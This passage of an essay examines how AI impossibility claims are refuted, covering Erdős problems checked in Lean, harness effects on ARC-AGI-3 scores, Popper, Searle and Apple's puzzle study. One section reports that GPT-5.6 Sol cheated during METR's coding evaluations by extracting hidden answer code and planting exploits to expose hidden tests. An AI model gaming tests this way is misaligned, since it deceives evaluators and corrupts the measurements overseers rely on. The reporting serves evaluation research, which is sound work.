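Later results avoid most of this uncertainty. In August 2026 Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems then open on his site, looking for the hardest and most interesting. The research group Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, as Adamczewski and Bloom describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*. A model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems together had solved 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. None of the models Epoch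 AI had tested by then had a published training cutoff later than June 2026, before any of the solutions appeared.

A computer check removes most doubt about whether a proof is valid, but a person still has to check that the Lean statement matches the problem. Sometimes the problem itself is ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an earlier project whose system worked on Erdős problem 741, part of which concerns the "density" of a set of numbers. The system disproved the statement for one definition of density and proved it for another, and the statement remains open for a third. Bloom's site now lists the problem as solved, but someone who had the third definition in mind could reasonably disagree.

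A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a paper and Lean code claiming to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two. One estimate in OpenAI's paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five, so it is weaker. Another estimate has a different bound and a different argument in Lean. The Lean check therefore doesn't show that the written proof is correct.

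Bastounis and colleagues illustrate the problem with a school-level example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, with a faulty proof that factorized the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, Astra returned a valid proof that used the correct factors. Someone who saw only that the Lean code passed might conclude that the original proof was sound.

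They don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If the Lean proof holds, it refutes the claim that no machine will ever settle the Navier–Stokes problem. Refuting the claim that no machine can write a correct research paper on the subject would require checking the written proof separately.

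A valid proof can also address a different problem from the one in the claim. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, a framework from particle physics, exists mathematically, and described this as part of another famous prize problem. In a blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objected that the official problem description excludes such a weak existence proof unless it comes with further results, which OpenAI had not supplied. If Woit is right, the proof could be valid and still not refute the claim that no machine will solve that part of the problem.

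### The model and the software around it

A system may complete the task and still fall outside the claim. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 led to a dispute over whether this had happened. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all the games, and a model's score depends partly on how few actions it needs.

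To play a game, a model needs a harness, the software that shows it the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensing long conversations. ARC Prize also varied the model's reasoning effort, a setting for how much it reasons before acting.

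| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. At launch, OpenAI presented the 99.9 per cent score as reaching the top of the benchmark. Many reports compared it with the 7.8 per cent that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored with the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mismatch and acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. In July, OpenAI had already published results with its own settings. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Strands Agents,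 which developed another harness, claims that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent.

The dispute affects claims about language models but not claims about machines in general, because a model with a harness is a machine. Under Harding and Sharadin's convention, the harness is a condition that an evaluator may vary, so the 99.9 per cent shows what Astra can do and refutes the claim that no language model can master these games. The claim that no language model can master them using only its own written notes is narrower, and the best relevant score is 62.7 per cent. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. It keeps the Standard harness to compare companies fairly, and because it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

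Tools make it harder to decide whether a demonstration refutes a claim. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to model the patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as "the combined performance of the model and its tools", since the human players had no such help. A critic who says that language models can't plan by themselves can point out that a search program found the route, and a defender can answer that the model wrote that program. Another run of the game won't settle the matter, because they disagree only about what "by themselves" means, and the critic has to say which tools the claim allows.

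Human help raises the same difficulty, because a proof built on a person's central idea would do little to refute the claim that machines can't have such ideas. During the work on Erdős problem 728, some people wrongly thought that one of the AI's outputs had relied on a person's observation. The mathematician Terence Tao vouched that the AI had solved the problem alone. The origin of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is more contentious. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

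### Success by cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. The model often cheated, which METR defines as improving its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

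The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Suppose somebody had claimed that no model of the time could complete half of all week-long coding tasks (about 40 working hours). Counting the cheating as success would refute the claim by a wide margin, but counting it as failure would not. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

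When a model cheats, nobody finds out whether it could have solved the task honestly. Scoring the attempt as a failure assumes it couldn't have, and scoring it as a success credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempt out avoids both errors, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also thinks the prompts and exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might have produced more honest attempts.

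Whether an attempt counts as cheating depends on the claim being tested. The attempts METR disallowed, for example, would be good evidence against a claim that no model can find a way around its own test.

A spending limit is also a rule about how an AI may reach a result. GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős problem 1, which concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which different selections always have different sums. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra found a counterexample, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the benchmark score because its $405 cost exceeded the limit. The disproof still refutes the claim that no AI will ever settle the question. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when the tests ran, so Epoch AI first used another model's prices, which gave Astra nearly twice the intended budget.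 Epoch AI later corrected the results.

For mathematical proofs, testers can enforce many of the rules automatically. Epoch AI's checker runs separately from the model and uses a clean copy of Lean, so a model can't pass by tampering with its own copy. The checker requires the submission to prove exactly the agreed statement and rejects any proof that adds assumptions.

### One success and dependable success

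A single success refutes "no machine will ever do X" but not "no machine will ever do X reliably". In further attempts by Epoch AI, with larger budgets and different settings, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once.

| Erdős problem | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |

Each of the five results refutes the claim that no AI could solve that problem. They are much weaker evidence of dependability. If Astra's success rate on problem 74 were only 61 per cent, it would still succeed in all six attempts about one time in twenty. For problems 548 and 571, one success in three attempts is compatible with any rate from about 1 to 91 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at least 95 per cent would take 59 successes in a row. Astra's six disproofs of problem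 74 cost about $160 each on average, so 59 would cost roughly $9,400. These calculations assume identical attempts, and Epoch AI's weren't identical.

A system can also be dependable on one problem without being dependable across a whole field. Epoch AI made two to five complete attempts at each of 56 of the other 63 problems, and none of the 172 attempts succeeded. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of reaching the five solutions at over $220,000 and concludes that AI breakthroughs on problems of this standard are "real but still fairly uncommon".

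Adamczewski and Bloom cite Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI admitted to unsuccessful attempts on other major problems in August without disclosing how many. Without that number, nobody can calculate a success rate. But a single correct proof of a hard theorem still refutes the claim that AI can never produce one, however many failures went unreported, because luck doesn't produce such proofs.

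Luck can produce good scores on easier tests. A program that guesses at random on five questions with four options each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right, but over 1,000 runs the chance of at least one perfect score is about 62 per cent. Publishing only a perfect run would make the program appear to have an ability it lacks. For tests like this, the number of attempts matters even when the claim is that no machine will ever pass.

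### Refutations that people withdraw

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 mathematical problems. A day later it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. Infobae reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worried about errors in those that Lean had not checked.

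When a demonstration fails in this way, the claim it seemed to refute is unrefuted again, but not verified. The claim gains hardly any support, since a model that makes a sign error today may produce a correct proof tomorrow. Popper allowed for mistaken observations by counting a theory as falsified only when people had found a reproducible effect that contradicted it, not just a few stray reports.

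How a result is reproduced depends on the task. Anyone with the files can recheck a Lean proof, even if the company withdraws the model that wrote it. To reproduce a benchmark score, somebody has to run the model again, preferably somebody independent of its developer. Evaluators can be only partly independent. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published post, although METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

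Fixing the test in advance gives a different kind of protection. Weil's announcement failed partly because nobody had established beforehand which problems were open or what would count as a solution. Bloom chose his 68 problems before the runs, and the Lean statements, budget and checking program left little room to reinterpret a result afterwards. Some trust is still necessary, because Epoch AI used AI to write 18 of the formal statements and was seeking further expert review of them when it announced the benchmark. Epoch AI also assumes that Lean has bugs, but expects them to let a false proof through only very rarely.

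## Claims that no demonstration could refute

The disputes over Erdős problems and ARC-AGI-3 were about facts that people could investigate, such as whether a proof was valid or which software surrounded a model. Some impossibility claims involve no such facts, because the people who make them would not accept any performance as evidence. No demonstration can refute these claims, so the slogan that impossibility claims can be refuted but never confirmed is only half true of them.

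### A sonnet written from feeling

The neurologist Geoffrey Jefferson made a claim that no demonstration could refute in his 1949 lecture *The mind of mechanical man*. He would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could produce a sonnet or a concerto out of "thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by putting symbols together at random, and know that it had done so. He added that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused. It could only signal such feelings artificially, which he called "an easy contrivance".

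A reader can judge whether a machine's sonnet is good but cannot tell from it whether the machine felt anything. Jefferson had already discounted the most obvious further evidence, the machine's own report of its feelings, because a machine that prints "I am sad" may only be signalling.

Turing replied that, in its most extreme form, this argument means that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same standard would apply to other people. This is solipsism, and Turing noted that people usually avoid arguing about it by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He then imagined an oral examination of the machine that wrote the sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the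 machine objects that nobody would want to be compared to one. When the examiner mentions Christmas, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call this an easy contrivance if the machine could keep it up. He expected most people who held Jefferson's view to abandon it rather than become solipsists.

A third option is to doubt that the machine has feelings without doubting that the neighbours do. People can rely on more than behaviour when they judge that their neighbours have feelings, because their neighbours also have bodies and brains like their own.

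### Searle's room

The philosopher John Searle took this option in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which attacked "strong AI", the thesis that a computer with the right program literally understands things. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the symbols by shape. People outside pass in a story and questions about it, and Searle follows the rules to pass back other symbols. The rules are so good that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he is doing just what a computer does when it runs a program, he concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

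A common reply is that Searle is only part of a system that includes the rules and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Supporters of the reply can insist that a second system in his head understands it even though he doesn't. Searle objected that their only reason for believing this is that the answers are right, when the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. But Searle also assumes something that supporters of the reply deny, which is that if the man notices no understanding, there is none.

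Searle gave behaviour some weight. If a robot behaved just like a person and he knew nothing more about it, he would find it "irresistible" to credit it with a mind. He would withdraw that judgement on learning that a program produced the behaviour. Everyone knows that digital computers run programs, so nothing a computer did could persuade him that its program gave it understanding.

Searle's claim is narrower than Jefferson's. He denied only that a program by itself could produce understanding. He thought that machines can think, because he counted brains as machines. He also left open whether some other chemistry could produce understanding, and compared this to the question of whether photosynthesis requires chlorophyll.

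### What an untestable claim gives up

Claims like Jefferson's and Searle's are about what produces the behaviour, and such claims are legitimate. A perfect counterfeit banknote looks and feels real, but it is still counterfeit because the right people didn't print it. Similarly, a machine may write sonnets without feeling anything, even if no sonnet could show this. People can still argue about it using thought experiments like Searle's or theories about how brains produce feelings.

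Karl Popper wrote in a lecture published as *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1962) that an untestable theory is not necessarily meaningless or unimportant. He considered the psychological theories of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler untestable, but did not doubt that both men had seen some things correctly. He also thought that untestable ideas could develop into testable ones. For example, if neuroscientists discovered which brain processes produce understanding, engineers could check whether a machine had them.

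Until then, people who hold such a claim can't use machines' failures as evidence for it. Suppose a critic is 80 per cent confident that a certain machine does not understand stories. The critic thinks that a machine that understands would always pass a test of questions about a story, and that one that doesn't would pass half the time. If the machine fails, the critic should become certain that it doesn't understand. If it passes, the critic's confidence should fall to about 67 per cent (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, against 0.2 × 1 = 0.2). But if the critic thinks both kinds of machine are equally likely to pass, neither a pass nor a failure should change the critic's confidence. Critics who cite a machine's blunders as proof that it doesn't understand, but dismiss its correct answers as irrelevant, are inconsistent.

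### Saving a claim by changing it

Other claims start out testable but become untestable when somebody rescues them from an unwelcome result. Popper's warning about this came from his experience in Vienna in 1919. He described a child's case to Adler, who immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings, although he had never seen the child. Popper realized that the theory could explain any behaviour. It could explain why one man would try to drown a child, to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and why another would die trying to save the child, to prove that he dared to attempt the rescue. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, predicted that the sun would bend starlight by a certain amount, and astronomers observing the eclipse of 1919 could have found that it didn't.

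Supporters can save even a testable theory from refutation by adding a convenient assumption or reinterpreting the theory. Popper called this a "conventionalist twist" and thought it was always possible, but that it lowered or destroyed the theory's scientific status. In his earlier book, he proposed rules to prevent it. Under these rules, an added assumption has to make the theory forbid more than before. Scientists may change a definition, but they then have to examine the theory again as if it were new.

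Some rescues satisfy these rules. When Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was disturbing Uranus's orbit. They calculated the planet's position and mass, and the discovery of Neptune confirmed the prediction, as the website Serious Science recounts. It can be hard to tell whether an added assumption rules out anything new. Popper's example of a bad rescue was the hypothesis that moving objects contract, which physicists had used to reconcile an older theory with the Michelson–Morley experiment on the speed of light. He wrote that the hypothesis could not be tested, and later admitted in a footnote that he was wrong about this.

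When a machine does something that was claimed to be impossible and someone revises the claim, two questions drawn from Popper's rules help in judging the new version. Does it rule out something definite, and did its author state it before the next result came in?

Suppose a critic said no machine would ever write a good sonnet, and a machine has now written one. If the critic replies that no machine will write a good sonnet *with real feeling*, no observation could refute the new claim. If the critic says instead that poetry editors who don't know the source will never rate a machine's sonnets as highly as those in leading magazines, a trial could refute the new claim. The original claim remains refuted in either case. If the critic waits for the result of such a trial and words the new claim to fit it, the claim may still be true, but that trial doesn't support it because the result could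 not have counted against it.

### The AI effect

The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Turing noticed something similar in 1950. He wrote that describing how a machine might do something supposedly impossible rarely impressed anyone, because people felt that any mechanical method must be "rather base".

This reaction is sometimes reasonable. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching through huge numbers of positions. It could do nothing else that people associate with intelligence. Anyone who had thought that only a generally intelligent machine could play chess so well was shown to be wrong, and was right to stop using chess as a test.

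The tendency becomes a conventionalist twist when people define intelligence as whatever machines can't do yet. Popper discusses a similar treatment of the melting point of lead. If melting at a certain temperature is part of the definition of lead, no experiment can show that lead melts at a different one, because a substance that did would not count as lead. If being beyond machines is part of the definition of intelligence, the claim that no machine will ever be intelligent is true whatever machines do, so we can't learn anything about machines from it.

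### ARC Prize's succession of benchmarks

ARC Prize has twice introduced a new benchmark as machines caught up with the old one, which might look like the AI effect. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles that need no special knowledge, but each requires the solver to work out a new rule. ARC Prize kept the format for ARC-AGI-2 but designed the puzzles to resist brute force, or trying huge numbers of possible solutions. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduces the third benchmark, which switches to interactive games.

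The scores below come from ARC Prize's own reports, including its launch announcement for ARC-AGI-3 (2026) and its review of the 2025 competition.

| Benchmark | Introduced | Early machine score | Later machine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 87.5% (preview of OpenAI's o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | At most 3% (released o3, April 2025) | 54% (Poetiq's system, built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, December 2025) |
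| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.26% (leading AI at launch) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

ARC Prize stated in advance what it would and would not accept as AGI, unlike someone who redefines intelligence after every result. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called the o3 result "a genuine breakthrough" but denied that passing the benchmark amounted to AGI, a point ARC Prize had made repeatedly that year. It said AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

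The same post predicted that ARC-AGI-2 would be difficult for o3, "potentially" holding it below 30 per cent, while a smart person would score over 95 per cent. Because of the word "potentially", no o3 score could strictly have refuted this prediction. The released o3's results were still consistent with it. The model scored no more than 3 per cent at its low and medium settings, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), although OpenAI had confirmed that this was not the version ARC Prize tested in December.

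ARC Prize's criterion makes it easy to show that existing systems are not AGI, since one task that is easy for people and hard for machines is enough. Showing that a system is AGI is much harder, because after any success somebody may still devise a new task that it fails. This resembles the retreat to the claim that there will always be something machines can't do, but here whoever says a gap remains between people and machines has to produce a task, which machines can then attempt.

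In September 2026 this requirement became harder to meet. Astra had mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games under one set of conditions, but ARC Prize declined to call it AGI, having said at launch that reaching the top of the benchmark would not prove AGI. It said future benchmarks might cover open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement. Neither is easy for ordinary people, so such a benchmark would not supply the kind of task that the 2024 criterion requires. It could still fit ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. But if ARC Prize denied that a system was AGI only because it failed at open-ended innovation, it would be departing from its 2024 criterion.

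Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and expected machines to keep needing more moves than people, even in games the machines could solve. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize acknowledged that its expectation still held for brute-force methods but not for leading models. Its president, Greg Kamradt, wrote on OpenAI's launch page that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark.

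### Promises without a date

An optimist's prediction that machines will one day do X also cannot be refuted if it gives no date, because machines that haven't done X by 2100 may still do it later. Popper wanted scientists to disregard a similar defence, the "bare appeal" to derivations that somebody will discover in the future. He mentions the philosopher Hugo Dingler, who believed that the theory of electricity would one day follow from Newton's theory of gravitation.

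Redefinition can also protect an optimistic claim from refutation. Searle reports a reply he heard at Berkeley, that even if he was right about digital computers, engineers would eventually build devices with whatever produces understanding in the brain, and that this would be artificial intelligence. Searle had no real objection, but pointed out that "artificial intelligence" would then mean anything artificial that produces and explains cognition. The original thesis, that mental processes are computations on symbols, was precise enough to attack, but the new version left him with no testable hypothesis to argue against.

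An undated prediction that machines will do X may still have good support. Steady progress on X makes the prediction more probable. For anyone who thinks a program could reproduce what brains do, so does the fact that human brains can do X. But years without success can count against the prediction only if its author said how soon success should come.

### Can puzzle scores refute the possibility of AI?

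In Mind Matters' *Is True Artificial Intelligence Possible?* (2024), computer engineer Eric Holloway argued that evidence could refute the claim that true AI, meaning AI that thinks like a human, is possible, even if the claim sets no deadline. His argument has four steps.

1. Mathematicians have proved that algorithms have limits. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, for example.
2. If the human mind can pass even one of these limits, it is not an algorithm, and true AI is impossible.
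3. People solve about 85 per cent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, while the best algorithm solves only 30 per cent.
4. Each puzzle requires the solver to derive a new principle, so one can model the solver as a "halting oracle", something that can tell whether any program will stop. No algorithm can be a halting oracle.

Holloway concluded that the scores strongly suggest the mind is not an algorithm, and that true AI has become a falsifiable theory. He compared this to physics experiments that refuted local realism, the view that particles can't affect each other at a distance.

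Local realism, however, is a universal claim that rules out certain measurement results, and physicists obtained those results. "True AI is possible" is an existential claim, and no score by the algorithms of 2024 contradicts it, because somebody may write a better algorithm. The scores refuted only the claim that algorithms already matched people on these puzzles. A later machine could refute the claim that no algorithm will ever do so.

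Holloway's fourth step would get around this problem if it were sound, because the halting theorem covers future algorithms too. But being able to model a puzzle solver as a halting oracle doesn't show that only a halting oracle could solve the puzzles. For any finite set of puzzles, there is an algorithm that solves them all by storing the answers. That algorithm would be useless on new puzzles, but because it exists, no finite record of correct answers can prove that a solver is not an algorithm.

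The third step soon went out of date. Holloway had said it remained to be seen how well the results would hold up. In December 2024, ARC Prize reported that the o3 preview scored 75.7 per cent on a set of 100 private puzzles, and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computing. The higher score cost about $4,560 per puzzle, but expense doesn't affect an argument about what algorithms can do in principle. ARC Prize added that a large combination of programs from its competition, each using little computing, could reach 81 per cent. If a score of about 85 per cent indicated a halting oracle, o3 would be one too, but o3 is a program, and by the theorem no program can be a halting oracle.

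Someone could have moved the argument to ARC-AGI-2 in April 2025, when the released version of o3 scored no more than 3 per cent. By December, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 54 per cent for Poetiq's system. Both are algorithms, so most of the tasks that o3 failed in April had always been solvable by an algorithm.

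## What a model's failure on a test shows about its abilities

A model that fails a test may still have the ability that the test measures, because the prompt, the tools, a limit on the length of its answer or a fault in the test can also cause the failure. Passing a sound test does show that the model has the ability. The low score of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-2 therefore didn't fully show what o3 could do, and it didn't show what other algorithms could do. Developers still have to claim that a model cannot do certain things, because decisions about releasing it can depend on those claims.

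### No successes in fifty attempts

Suppose a model attempts a task *n* times and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 0.05:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation is rough for small samples and very good for large ones.

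| Attempts, all failures | 3/*n* | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 25 | 12% | 11.3% |
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

A model that fails all fifty attempts at a task could still have a success rate of almost 6 per cent, which may be high enough to matter. At that rate, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 99.8 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Even at 1 per cent, the chance is 63 per cent.

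The bound applies only to the prompt, tools and settings that the tester used and to the kind of task in the sample. Fifty failures on fifty different tasks limit the model's average success rate on tasks of that kind, but the model may still be good at a few of them. In Epoch AI's tests on Erdős problems, for example, no problem that stayed unsolved received more than five complete attempts. Five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45 per cent on that problem, and two failures with a rate of up to 78 per cent. The attempts also have to be independent. If a tester turns off the randomness in a model's output, fifty runs of one prompt will give nearly the same answer and be little more informative than a single run.

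### Lower bounds and upper bounds

More attempts reduce statistical uncertainty but don't correct for a tester using the model badly. For this reason, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argued that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds. A success shows that the model can do at least that much. After a failure, the model might still succeed with further training, different software around it or a new way of interacting with it, and evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of it.

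Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which succeeded on only 5 per cent of a group of tasks in one cybersecurity evaluation. When another team tested the same model with better elicitation, it succeeded on 71 per cent at the first attempt and on 100 per cent with repeated attempts. If the first evaluation had used 200 tasks, the usual 95 per cent interval around its score would have run from about 2 to 9 per cent. With 2,000 tasks, the interval would have been narrower but still far below 71 per cent.

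Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failure to elicit an ability "does not on its own provide strong evidence" that the model lacks it. This is right about evaluations like the first one of GPT-4 Turbo, but it is less convincing as a general rule, because some failures come after much more effort than others. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess whether people can misuse a model, if the evaluators are better than any attacker at getting results from it. Evaluators might manage this by using versions that attackers can't obtain, such as one without safety training. They would lose this advantage if somebody stole or published the model's parameters.

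A model that answers 60 per cent of the questions in a standard set will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but real tasks don't come from standard sets. A pass proves an ability under the conditions of the test, but this lower bound may not hold elsewhere, where the model may do better or worse.

### Apple's puzzles

A dispute in 2025 shows how much work it can take to find out what a failure means. Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

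- In Tower of Hanoi, the model moves *N* disks from one peg to another, using a third, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ᴺ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, it swaps *N* red and *N* blue checkers along a line with one empty space, which takes (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, *N* actors and their *N* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
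- In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks.

The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and used simulators to check every move. The accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini declined as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to nearly zero. Near that point, the models began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving a model the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

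The sample size alone does little to weaken the result, and the serious objections concerned the test's design. A model with an 11 per cent success rate at one problem size could still get all 25 answers wrong, but if it scores zero at one size after another, it is unlikely to have that rate at all of them.

Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, yet models scored zero for failing to get them across. Other puzzles had solutions too long to write down. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, listing the solution to the Tower of Hanoi takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks, about 82,000 for 13, which is over the limit, and about 328,000 for 15. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that it was cutting its list of moves short because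 the pattern continued. A program that only checks lists of moves would score that as a failure to solve the puzzle.

The Blocks World prompt had a different flaw. It asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any valid one, but the checking program accepted any valid solution. A model that followed the instructions may have tried to solve a harder problem than the one it was scored on.

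Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. The models were very accurate and answered in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen admitted running too few trials for firm statistics. These successes refute the claim that the models had no way to produce a solution for 15 disks, but they don't show that the models could carry out the steps themselves. Shojaee and colleagues replied that standard programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data, and compared using tools to using software in an exam that tests whether students can integrate by hand. As with the harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, the two sides are partly arguing about which claim the test was meant to check.

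In a later version of *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. This did little to weaken their case, because most of the failures had begun on much smaller puzzles. The models failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and at Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24. In Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. By Lawsen's own estimate, listing 255 moves takes only about 2,550 tokens.

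Lawsen conceded that most models failed well before the limit and suggested that they misjudge how much they can write and stop too soon. This would explain an unfinished list, but it is a poor explanation for failing an 11-move puzzle or making a wrong move about 40 moves into a solution for eight disks.

Another possibility is that the models make occasional slips, which ruin long solutions. A model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time would complete 255 moves without error about 8 per cent of the time, and 1,023 moves about 0.003 per cent of the time, so a constant error rate could look like a sudden collapse. To test whether random sampling was responsible, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness turned off, and the collapse remained. But a model can still slip without randomness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are better evidence against a constant error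 rate. It got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks before its first error but fewer than 50 with 12, and a constant rate would put the first error at about the same move in both.

The same experiment also shows that a failure may apply only to the settings tested. In Blocks World, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at four blocks when run without randomness, but not until 30 with ordinary sampling. A tester who had used only the first setting would have concluded that the model couldn't rearrange four blocks.

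The remaining finding is that several leading models of early 2025, without tools and with these prompts and settings, failed short puzzles that have solutions, and did no better when given the algorithm. The version that Shojaee and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference later that year still describes "a fundamental inference-time scaling limitation" of reasoning models. The experiments support this claim much less well, because it concerns a whole class of models and the limits of their design, while the evidence is failures by a few models in that class.

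### Supporting "this model cannot"

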